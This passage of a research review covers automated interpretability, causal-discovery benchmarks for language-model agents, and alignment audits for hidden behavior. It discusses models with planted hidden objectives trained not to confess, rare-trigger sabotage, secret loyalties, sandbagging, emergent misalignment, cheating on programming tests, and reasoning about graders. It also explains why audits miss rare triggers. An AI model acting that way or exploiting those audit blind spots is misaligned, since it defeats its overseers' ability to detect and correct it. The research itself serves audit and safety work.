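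To evaluate this process, Wang and colleagues had Mechanist test the main claims of 16 recent papers without access to the papers or their code. Three human experts scored its work between 83% and 92% on data use, design, execution and analysis, roughly 9 to 13 points above Claude Code's scores. In one test, Mechanist used held-out data to tune the strength of an intervention, whereas Claude Code used a fixed value.

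These scores are weak evidence of Mechanist's ability to find a mechanism, because the team supplied the claims. The team evaluated Mechanist's own hypotheses separately, by having a language model rate them for novelty, impact and testability. A false hypothesis can score well on all three. Neither evaluation measures how often Mechanist proposes the correct mechanism when nobody has told it what to look for.

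### Language models as causal discoverers

Two 2026 benchmarks test a related skill under more controlled conditions. In both, a program generates a random structural causal model (SCM), so a language model can't recall the answer and researchers can check every causal arrow in its answer.

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) placed agents in a simulated laboratory where hidden equations connect the properties of crystals. An agent studies past measurements, changes some properties of one crystal, and predicts another crystal's frequency. The team also scored the agent's proposed graph with F1, which combines precision (the share of proposed arrows that are real) and recall (the share of real arrows that the agent proposed).

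With six variables and only passive data, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time, but its causal graphs had an F1 of 0.47. When it could also choose interventions, its predictions were less accurate (80%) but its graphs were better (F1 of 0.80). Interventions worked poorly without enough passive data, because the agents first needed some observations to narrow down the possibilities.

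Agents also tended to stop too soon. They left about half of their interventions unused, and in failed runs their final hypothesis often contradicted data they had already collected. Asking GPT-5-mini to check its hypothesis against those data before answering raised its accuracy on four-variable problems from 48% to 60%.

In September, Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026) compared language models with the PC algorithm in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, using 48 graphs with four to seven variables and 15 to 50 passive samples. For the active tests, they gave PC a simple rule for choosing interventions to determine the direction of the edges it had left undirected.

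| Method | Data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | Passive | 82.6% | 10.0% | 13.6% |
| PC | Passive, then interventions | 66.9% | 32.8% | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Passive | 38.9% | 34.5% | 36.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Passive, then interventions | 35.0% | 29.6% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Passive | 74.1% | 19.2% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Passive, then interventions | 36.3% | 19.3% | 22.9% |
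| Random graphs | None | 35.0% | 25.0% | 23.6% |

Interventions tripled PC's score but didn't help either language model, and GPT-5.4 did no better than random guessing. PC scored low without interventions partly because it is designed to leave a line undirected when the data don't determine its direction. However, Claude beat PC at the two levels with the fewest samples per variable and the most noise. Giving the language models statistical tests didn't improve their scores, because they ran more tests and made fewer interventions.

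PC's lead on this benchmark doesn't make it the better choice for activations, because the benchmark satisfies PC's assumptions and a trained network violates them. Labs have also released stronger models since these tests. The more lasting lesson is probably that an agent that can intervene won't necessarily learn from the results.

### What interventions can reject

*Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (Zheng, Verma and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents should never supply causal arrows, even as suggestions to a discovery algorithm. Once a model's suggestions enter the search, nobody can tell whether an arrow in the final graph reflects the data, a common belief or a hallucinated mechanism. This objection is strong in fields such as medicine, where experiments are expensive, but weaker for neural networks, because researchers can test an arrow from any source by changing the cause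 and measuring the effect.

The interventions have to be real, though. In Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, a language model lists candidate graphs and then answers questions such as whether one variable would change if someone set another. A separate program updates the weight of each graph G:

new weight of G ∝ old weight of G × (1 − η if G predicted the answer, η if it did not),

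where η is the assumed error rate. On a set of written causal puzzles, this raised one model's F1 from 34% to 93%. But nobody intervened on anything, because the model answered from the text of the puzzle. If two graphs imply the same correlations, a list of those correlations can't tell it which answer is right. The authors' larger benchmark is also a weak test, since the correct answer is always no and a program that always said no would score 100%.

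The formula illustrates a limit that also applies to real interventions. A graph that the language model leaves off the list has a weight of zero, which stays zero whatever it is multiplied by. More experiments can therefore rule out every wrong candidate without producing the right one.

Agents are likely to miss some mechanisms because they learn from human writing what a plausible mechanism looks like. Mechanist's distinction between its own knowledge and other people's beliefs came from research on human psychology. Mechanist's hypotheses became less varied when Wang and colleagues removed the database of AI studies. A language model can combine known ideas into mechanisms that no one has described, but it may rarely suggest one that resembles nothing in the literature.

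This could go wrong with the networks that test divisibility by six. An agent would almost certainly propose that they add up the digits, as a person might, whereas Saulus and colleagues suspect that they use a shortcut. The agent could use an intervention to rule out the digit-sum hypothesis, but it would still have to think of the shortcut. If the unknown mechanism acted only on rare inputs, the agent's other hypotheses might pass every test, leaving it no reason to keep looking.

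Researchers can make an agent less dependent on its first ideas by having it start from the network's activations. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) combines a loop that tests competing explanations with one that searches for features worth explaining. The second loop compares how prompts cluster in the activations, although the agent still writes the prompts. Researchers could also give an agent subspaces found by a statistical method. A subspace that affects the output but fits none of the agent's hypotheses would at least show where an explanation is missing.

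## What automatic discovery offers audits for unanticipated behavior

An alignment audit examines an AI system for hidden or unintended behavior. Auditors who suspect a particular behavior can write prompts that test for it. But a model might also pursue an objective its developers never intended, or behave normally until it meets a rare trigger, and nobody may have thought to test for either. Auditors can't start with interchange interventions in these cases because they have no high-level model to test, so a procedure that found variables automatically would help most here. But the guarantees for such procedures cover less than an auditor needs, so the case for using them rests mainly on experiments.

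### Rare triggers

The theorems about independent sources, sparse dictionaries and paired texts apply only to variables that change in the data. Suppose a model sabotages its answer whenever a certain phrase appears in the input, and the phrase appears in one input in 100,000. If the variable that detects the phrase is zero on all other inputs, activations recorded on those inputs look the same as they would if the mechanism didn't exist, so no analysis of them can recover it.

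The probability that n independent inputs all miss a trigger with frequency p is

(1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn).

| Inputs sampled | Chance of missing the trigger entirely |
|---|---|
| 300 | 99.7% |
| 100,000 | 37% |
| 300,000 | 5% |

Meherab and colleagues learned each of their Causal Concept Graphs from 300 questions, which would almost certainly not include this trigger. But if a model answers a million requests a day, about ten of them would contain it. A single example is unlikely to be enough for discovery, since statistical methods usually require data in which a variable changes many times. Auditors would need ten million inputs to expect 100 examples.

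Automated searches for odd behavior can also miss rare triggers. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system in which an agent reads a model's responses, flags anything unexpected, and edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in just 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Nobody had to suspect this mistake beforehand. But each evaluation run used 4,714 prompts, which have only about a 5% chance of including a trigger that appears in one of every 100,000 prompts.

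Testing a model on more inputs doesn't help if none of them trigger the behavior. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models with a hidden loyalty that shows only in narrow circumstances. Automated audits couldn't reliably tell these models from normal ones, and a manual check confirmed that the loyal behavior never appeared in the audit conversations. Joshi and colleagues compare this kind of situation to two iron filings, one of which is magnetized. The filings look and weigh the same, and you need a magnet to tell them apart.

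Auditors have the model's weights, which contain the mechanism even if it has never been active. But the methods with identifiability guarantees learn from activations.

### Motives that always change together

A motive can also vary constantly in the data and still be impossible to separate from another. Suppose a model chooses its answers partly by how much they help the user, h, and partly by how much they please the user, a:

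preference for an answer = w₁h + w₂a.

Helpful answers to ordinary requests are usually pleasing too. If approval (a) equals helpfulness (h) throughout the data, auditors can learn only the sum of their weights, w₁ + w₂. A purely helpful model, with weights (1, 0), and a purely approval-seeking one, with weights (0, 1), then behave identically on that data.

Suppose a user wants to hear that a dangerous plan is safe. Agreeing would please the user but do harm, so a = 1 and h = −1. The helpful model gives this answer a preference of −1 and the approval-seeking model gives it +1, but the auditors could not have told from the original data which model they had. As with sentiment and topic, a sparse shift autoencoder would return one direction for both motives. Steering along that direction would change how helpful the answers were, which would seem to confirm that the direction meant "helpfulness".

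Inputs on which the two motives conflict would separate them. An auditor who has thought of approval-seeking can easily write such inputs. Otherwise, the auditor can only collect the most varied data possible, without knowing which motives remain merged.

### Variables without names

Even if a method separates every motive, it returns numbered coordinates, and someone still has to work out what each one represents. When a guarantee holds up to order and scale, the scale can be negative, so the theorem doesn't determine whether a high value means more deception or less.

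Saulus and colleagues named the factors in their divisibility networks by comparing each one with concepts they had listed beforehand. A factor for an unlisted concept would have matched nothing, and an auditor could mistake it for noise. Language models can propose labels without a list, but those labels tend to be familiar concepts. Joshi and colleagues warn against projecting human ideas onto structure that may be alien to us, and suggest that some variables may need new words.

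If the evidence identifies only a block of coordinates, any label applies to the whole block, which Zaghw and colleagues consider the stable unit for interventions.

### Persona features and emergent misalignment

Despite these limits, researchers have found important variables that they hadn't specified in advance. One of the clearest examples concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in general. After OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o to give wrong advice about car maintenance, it suggested bank robbery and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money.

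In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), the OpenAI team looked for the cause by comparing the model before and after training:

1. Run both versions on 44 prompts that tend to bring out the bad behavior, and record the average activation of each of the 2.1 million features in a sparse autoencoder (SAE).
2. Rank the features by how much their activation increased, and keep the top 1,000.
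3. Add each feature's direction to the original GPT-4o's activations. Keep the ten features that cause the most misaligned answers while leaving at least 90% of responses coherent.
4. Read the texts that activate these ten features most strongly.

The strongest feature responded to quotes from morally questionable characters, so the team named it "toxic persona". Several others responded to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. Testing 1,000 features raises the risk of chance matches, but these ten had similar effects in several separately trained models.

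A language model learns to imitate many characters from its training text. The features suggest that training on bad advice may strengthen a character who would give such advice and who does other harmful things too. When the team rewarded a reasoning model for insecure code, the model sometimes wrote in its reasoning about having a "bad boy persona", which is a similar clue.

Internal features may also reveal a problem before behavioral tests do. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when 5% of the training examples were bad, whereas misaligned answers appeared only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. In another experiment, the feature became more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks, although that model scored 0% on the main misalignment test. This makes the coverage problem somewhat less severe, because auditors need inputs on which the feature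 changes, and it can change on inputs where the model still behaves well.

Later work supports the basic finding. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), steering single features in open-weight models produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering them in the opposite direction brought misaligned models' behavior close to normal. The team searched a million web documents for the features' likely origins and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the relevant subspace before any misaligned training. It also tests whether persona is separate from writing style, because earlier work on activations had found the two entangled.

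Still, this audit was easy in several ways. Wang and colleagues already knew about the misbehavior, had prompts that produced it, and could grade it automatically. They could also compare the model with an almost identical version from before a brief round of training. When they ranked the features using only the training data, not the 44 prompts, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, which is encouraging because a person can read 100 labels. But step 3 selects features by whether they cause a known behavior, and the team doesn't know how that step would work for an unknown one. A label such as "sarcasm in fiction" would probably not alarm anyone who didn't already know about the misbehavior.

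### Audits of models with planted behaviors

Researchers test how well auditors find unanticipated behavior by planting a behavior in a model and asking others to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective related to exploiting its reward, and three teams found it. SAE features were among the techniques they used. An exercise with human teams is hard to repeat because the participants know the answer afterwards.

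In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. After each investigation the agent made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any was right.

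| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many responses with their first words fixed | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's activations. Each uses a second language model to generate varied prompts. The same techniques did no better than ordinary chat when the agent had to write the prompts itself.

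The internal tools included SAEs, steering, and activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. How much these tools helped depended on how the team had trained the models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behavior from written descriptions of it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. They made little difference on models that had learned from example conversations. With the stronger training against confessing, agents did slightly worse with internal tools than without them.

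Internal tools helped the agent find one model's bias against AI regulation. It succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone, 8 of 16 with an SAE and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 with each of two prompting tools. In another model, which cheated on programming tests, the SAE revealed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but agents then asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest that it may narrow as agents become more capable.

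### How the planting affects the score

The dependence on training method raises the question of which planted behaviors resemble natural ones. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that each quirk was about equally strong under all of them. They then trained more models on these models' outputs.

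Auditors using activation oracles identified the quirk with an average accuracy of 41.1% in the directly trained models, but only 16.3% in models trained on those models' outputs. Accuracy was also low (10.8%) when the team built the quirk into one of the model's normal training stages, which is probably closer to how an unintended behavior would arise. The models have only about a billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to larger ones. But a tool's success on one set of planted behaviors is weak evidence that it will succeed on others.

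The best results also generally required comparison with the original model, as in the persona study. An auditor of a new frontier model may not have an earlier version that is both similar enough to compare and known to be safe.

### Descriptions of activations

Activation oracles have to be given a question. In a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), one network instead writes a free-form description of an activation, and a second network tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

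Developers already use NLAs in audits before releasing models. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, report that researchers used them while training Claude Opus 4.8 and found cases where the model appeared to be reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor its output mentioned grading. An auditor who read only the transcript could miss this reasoning.

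Such descriptions often contain false claims, so it is hard to know how far to trust them. Karvonen and colleagues used the cases that CHIVE had investigated to test whether descriptions of activations help explain natural behavior. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the model's behavior. It did this both with the transcript alone and with the addition of an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE.

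None of the three tools improved its predictions. Across the settings tested on Gemma-3-27B, the tools changed the area under the ROC curve by between −0.012 and +0.004. The descriptions usually mentioned both the behavior and the part of the prompt that caused it. But when the edit did change the behavior, the NLA's descriptions stated a causal link between the two only 0.6% of the time. The tools gave observational evidence, but the question was how an intervention would change the behavior.

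This seems to conflict with the 14 successes out of 16 in AuditBench. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviors are easier to spot because they leave unusual content in the activations that doesn't come from the prompt. The cause of natural behavior is often an ordinary feature of the prompt, so nothing stands out. Their test is also limited to prompt edits and doesn't cover hidden objectives, and the agent couldn't intervene on the model because that would have nearly revealed the answer. Better oracles might improve the results, although *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that oracles trained for narrow tasks matched simple linear probes but never clearly beat them.

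Karvonen and colleagues also question whether auditors need these tools to generate hypotheses. They took four published cases in which researchers had used an NLA to explain a strange behavior, such as answering an English prompt in Russian, and gave older Claude models only a description of each behavior. The models named the published cause within their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a frontier model can usually guess roughly the right cause within 10 to 100 tries. If so, they argue, choosing between hypotheses is an important skill to improve.

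Sheshadri and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that checking a hypothesis is easy and generating the right one is hard. The conclusions probably differ because the auditors knew different things at the start. Someone had already noticed the Russian answers, whereas the AuditBench agent had to find out what was wrong. Audits for unanticipated behavior are more like AuditBench, and Karvonen and colleagues accept that scanning many transcripts for unusual descriptions is a real use of NLAs.

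### What an empty result shows

Suppose that auditors initially give a model a 10% chance of having a hidden objective, and that their audit finds such objectives 22% of the time, the average success rate on the hardest models in AuditBench. If they find nothing, and the method never raises a false alarm, the probability falls to

(0.10 × 0.78) / (0.10 × 0.78 + 0.90) ≈ 8%.

A 58% success rate, the best in the table above, would reduce it to about 4.5%. These estimates are probably too optimistic, since each AuditBench agent had ten guesses and natural behaviors may be harder to find.

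AuditBench also can't show how often auditors would accuse a harmless model, because every model in it has a planted behavior. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included three harmless models among its five, and auditors had to decide which of the five were hiding their abilities. At first they classified only one model correctly and wrongly accused all three harmless ones. Once they could also train the models, they classified two correctly.

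Sometimes the reading tool itself fails. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) trained oracles on the activations of models that were hiding a secret word. The oracles developed a blind spot for that word, so their failure to report it was little evidence that it was absent from the activations.

Ordinary testing can provide limited evidence that a model lacks a bad behavior. If 100,000 independent inputs produce no bad behavior, auditors can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3 in 100,000. This bound applies only to inputs like those tested and to behavior the auditors would recognize. It doesn't cover a model that acts differently when it detects a test.

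### Leads for testing and evidence for assurance

Discovery methods are already useful as a source of leads, because auditors can test a lead and drop it if it fails. Assurance is harder to provide, because it requires a claim about everything the method did not find.

| Output | Use as a lead now | What assurance would need |
|---|---|---|
| Features that change during training | Steer the suspicious ones and watch the behavior | Evidence that any harmful change would show up in some feature |
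| Descriptions of activations | Choose transcripts to examine, then test the claims with new prompts | Known rates of false and missing claims for natural behavior |
| Circuits and attribution graphs | Choose which components to swap | Evidence that the rest of the network can't cause the behavior on other inputs |
| Variables from a method with a guarantee | Label them and change them one at a time | Checks that the assumptions hold, and data in which every relevant variable changes |

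A complete high-level model would have to be extraordinarily accurate to rule out a hidden mechanism. A model that predicted the network's output on 99.99% of inputs would still be wrong on ten in every 100,000, and a trigger that appears in one of every 100,000 inputs could easily be among those ten. Auditors would need to examine the errors individually instead of treating them as noise.

### Whether useful proxies are enough

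Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that interpretability researchers should worry less about finding the true variables. They proposed a pragmatic approach, in which researchers choose measurable tasks that stand in for an ultimate goal and keep whichever methods improve performance on them. On this view, a tool that helps auditors find planted objectives is worth using, even if no one has proved what its features represent. The approach also guards against relying on measures such as reconstruction error and readable labels, which can look good when a method has found nothing important.

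The history of NLAs supports that concern. Bazzani and Mossing found that longer training kept improving reconstruction, but a test resembling actual use showed that the descriptions became worse at revealing the steps behind a math answer. Researchers who measured only reconstruction error would have kept training and ended up with a less useful tool.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy matters only if it carries over to the real goal, which requires that no other internal explanation does equally well on the proxy but fails elsewhere. They point to probes built on SAE features that stopped working when the data changed, and argue that the training data hadn't determined which features would generalize. An identifiability result can show in advance which assumption to check and what will go wrong if it fails.

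The evidence from planted behaviors favors this reply, since activation oracles did well on some of them and much worse on others that were equally strong. But researchers discovered this by building more varied proxies, and no current theorem would have predicted the drop from 41.1% to 16.3%. Karvonen and colleagues defend checkable proxies by arguing that a tool that fails on them deserves less trust on questions nobody can check. That is a good reason to reject a tool that fails, but accepting one for a safety decision requires more than a pass. Its developers should at least show that it works across several ways of planting a behavior, at matched strength, with harmless models included.
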